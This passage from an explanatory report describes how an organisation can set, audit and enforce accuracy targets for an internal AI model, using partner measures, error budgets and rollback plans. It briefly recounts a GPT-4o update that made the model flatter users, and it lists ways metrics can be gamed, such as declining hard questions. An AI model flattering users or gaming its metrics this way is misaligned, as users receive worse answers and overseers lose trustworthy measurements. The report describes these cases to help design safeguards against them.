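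User feedback can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The case shows that users can approve of a model that has got worse, which is a risk for any target based on user reports. It doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because several changes probably contributed.

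#### The case for targets

A target can work even when people game it. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), from the British research institute IFS, examined 2011 to 2013, when most hospitals were meeting the target. More than 10% of patients left the emergency department in the last ten minutes before the limit, and hospitals admitted about 12% more patients than they otherwise would have, some plausibly just to meet the target. Yet the target cut waits by about 20 minutes on average. Among affected patients, deaths within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The benefit was largest for conditions where speed matters, such as sepsis and stroke, and absent for several cancers, as expected if faster treatment saved the lives.

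*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), the journal version of this research, reports a 14% fall in mortality. The institute's figures work out to a relative fall of about 3%, so the two estimates probably cover deaths over different periods.

Comparisons within the United Kingdom also suggest that targets work better when missing them has consequences. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all aimed to reach 75% of the most urgent emergency calls within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that only England met this target, and only England publicly shamed services that missed it. Some of the English figures were the "corrected" ones, so the true gap is probably smaller.

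Bevan, who had documented the gaming, defended targets in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009). He argued that gaming shows people take targets seriously, and that the remedy is audits and random checks. He declared as a competing interest that he had helped run the star ratings.

The four-hour target did good despite the gaming because hospitals met it for many patients by treating them sooner. But a developer can meet each of the original targets on the assistant's sheet without improving the answers.

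### Giving each measure a partner

Manheim recommends imagining how someone could game a metric before adopting it. For each of these measures, the exercise suggests a second one that gets worse when someone takes the easy route:

| Measure | Easy way to meet it | Partner that exposes this |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | give every answer the same confidence | resolution, measured by AUROC |
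| Hallucination rate | decline difficult questions | share of questions answered |
| Citation verification | cite less | share of claims with a supporting citation |
| User-reported hallucinations | make reporting difficult | error rate in a random audit |

A partner measure needs its own minimum, set in advance. In the earlier 200-question test, the assistant gave 170 answers, 20 of them wrong. Suppose its developer makes it decline 40 more questions, including 15 that it would have got wrong. The error rate among answers falls from 11.8% to 3.8%, but the share of questions answered also falls, from 85% to 65%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what staff do when they get no answer. Without a minimum, the organisation would have to decide this after seeing the lower error rate, which could bias its decision.

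Manheim points out that adding measures doesn't help if people can exploit all of them in the same way. If the developer tunes the assistant on the audit questions, every number in the table except the count of user reports could improve. The organisation should therefore draw new questions for every audit and keep them from the developer until grading is complete. It should also sample from the whole quarter. Some English hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while they knew they were being measured.

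### The rewritten target sheet

The new sheet still has three targets. User reports no longer have a limit and instead accompany the error rate.

| | Confidence | Citations | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original line | calibration error at most 0.05 | at least 95% verified | user-reported hallucinations under 1% |
| New target | ECE at most 0.05 | at least 95% pass | at most 0.4% wrong |
| Population | last quarter's questions that departments marked as hard before seeing the answers | all citations in last quarter's answers | all of last quarter's answers |
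| Denominator | answers with a readable percentage | citations | answers given, without abstentions |
| Method | percentage shown to staff; one group per stated value, or ten equal-sized groups; debiased estimate | two reviewers confirm a current document, correct details and a passage that supports the whole statement | two reviewers with current policies; partly wrong counts as wrong |
| Random sample | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
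| 95% interval | met if all of it is at or below 0.05 | met with up to 36 failures, missed with 64 or more | met with up to 8 errors, missed with 24 or more |
| Partner | AUROC at least 0.75 | at least 80% of statements needing a source have full support | at least 90% of questions answered; confirmed and mistaken user reports published |

The first line uses hard questions because an assistant that is nearly always right can meet an ECE target without ever warning anyone.

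The 90% minimum for questions answered is based on the October audit, in which the assistant answered about 93%. The other two minimums are provisional, and the organisation should review them after the first round. The 95% figure for citations is also a judgement. It is stricter than the medical baseline because short internal policies are easier to cite correctly than research papers.

The third line would take each reviewer about 330 hours, at five minutes for each of 4,000 answers. An organisation that can't spare that time could instead improve its checks on high-stakes answers. If people caught 80% of severe errors, the ceiling would be 1%, and 1,500 answers would be enough to confirm a measured rate of 0.5%.

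### What follows a miss

Google warns that a target with no agreed response is only another number to report. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a model for an online game. If failures over four weeks exceed the number the target allows, called the error budget, the team stops all releases except urgent fixes until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation, and the chief technology officer settles disputes. The policy is explicitly not a punishment, which gives people less reason to hide errors.

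The assistant's budget is 200 wrong answers a month, so one outdated policy that causes more than 40 would trigger an investigation. Halting releases is not enough, though, because the assistant would go on giving wrong answers in the meantime. The organisation needs responses that reduce harm immediately:

| Wrong answers in the sample of 4,000 | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | continue, and correct the errors found |
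| 9 to 23 | investigate; don't extend use; draw a new sample next quarter |
| 24 to 97 | investigate; switch off the subjects with the most severe errors; add human review to the rest |
| 98 or more | withdraw the assistant or return to an earlier version |

With 98 errors, the whole interval is above 2%, so the harm would exceed the limit even if review caught 90% of severe errors. A single severe error with an unknown cause can also justify switching off a subject immediately, whatever the audit found.

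At October's rate of 1.0%, the assistant would make about 40 errors in such a sample, enough to require restrictions and review. Reviewers would have to catch 80% of severe errors to bring the expected number they miss back to five a month, or 88% if the true rate is at the top of the interval. The organisation could instead limit the assistant to 20,000 answers a month, but switching off the riskiest subjects would probably be better.

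Investigators should first check whether the assistant or the measurement is at fault, since a grader working from an old policy can produce a false miss. They should then look for a shared cause, such as a missing document, and for errors concentrated in one department.

The technical means to withdraw an update have to be in place before anyone needs them. OpenAI finished releasing its flattering update on a Friday. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night to reduce the damage, then began fully restoring the earlier version on the Monday, which took about a day. It then committed to blocking releases over hallucination and other behavioural problems, even when user tests look good. Previously it had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress.

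### When to measure again

Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes. That figure is for conventional software, but it is a good reason to repeat the audit after any change to the model, its instructions, its search tool or its documents. A supplier may describe an update as minor, but OpenAI concluded from its own case that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The contract should require notice of every model change, and the organisation should test the new version on a sample of recent questions before staff use it.

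A small continuous sample can give early warning between full audits. Bizzi, the invoice-processing company, normally has a model grade 1% of its output and raises this to 5% when the hallucination rate passes its warning level. At 50,000 answers a month, that would be an increase from 500 graded answers to 2,500.

The thresholds also need review. The Australian Government tells agencies to reconsider their choice of metrics over a system's life. The organisation should recalculate the assistant's ceiling whenever the volume of questions, the share of errors that are severe or the share that people catch changes. If staff begin to ask 100,000 questions a month, the limit of five uncaught severe errors requires a ceiling of 0.2%, even though the assistant has not changed.
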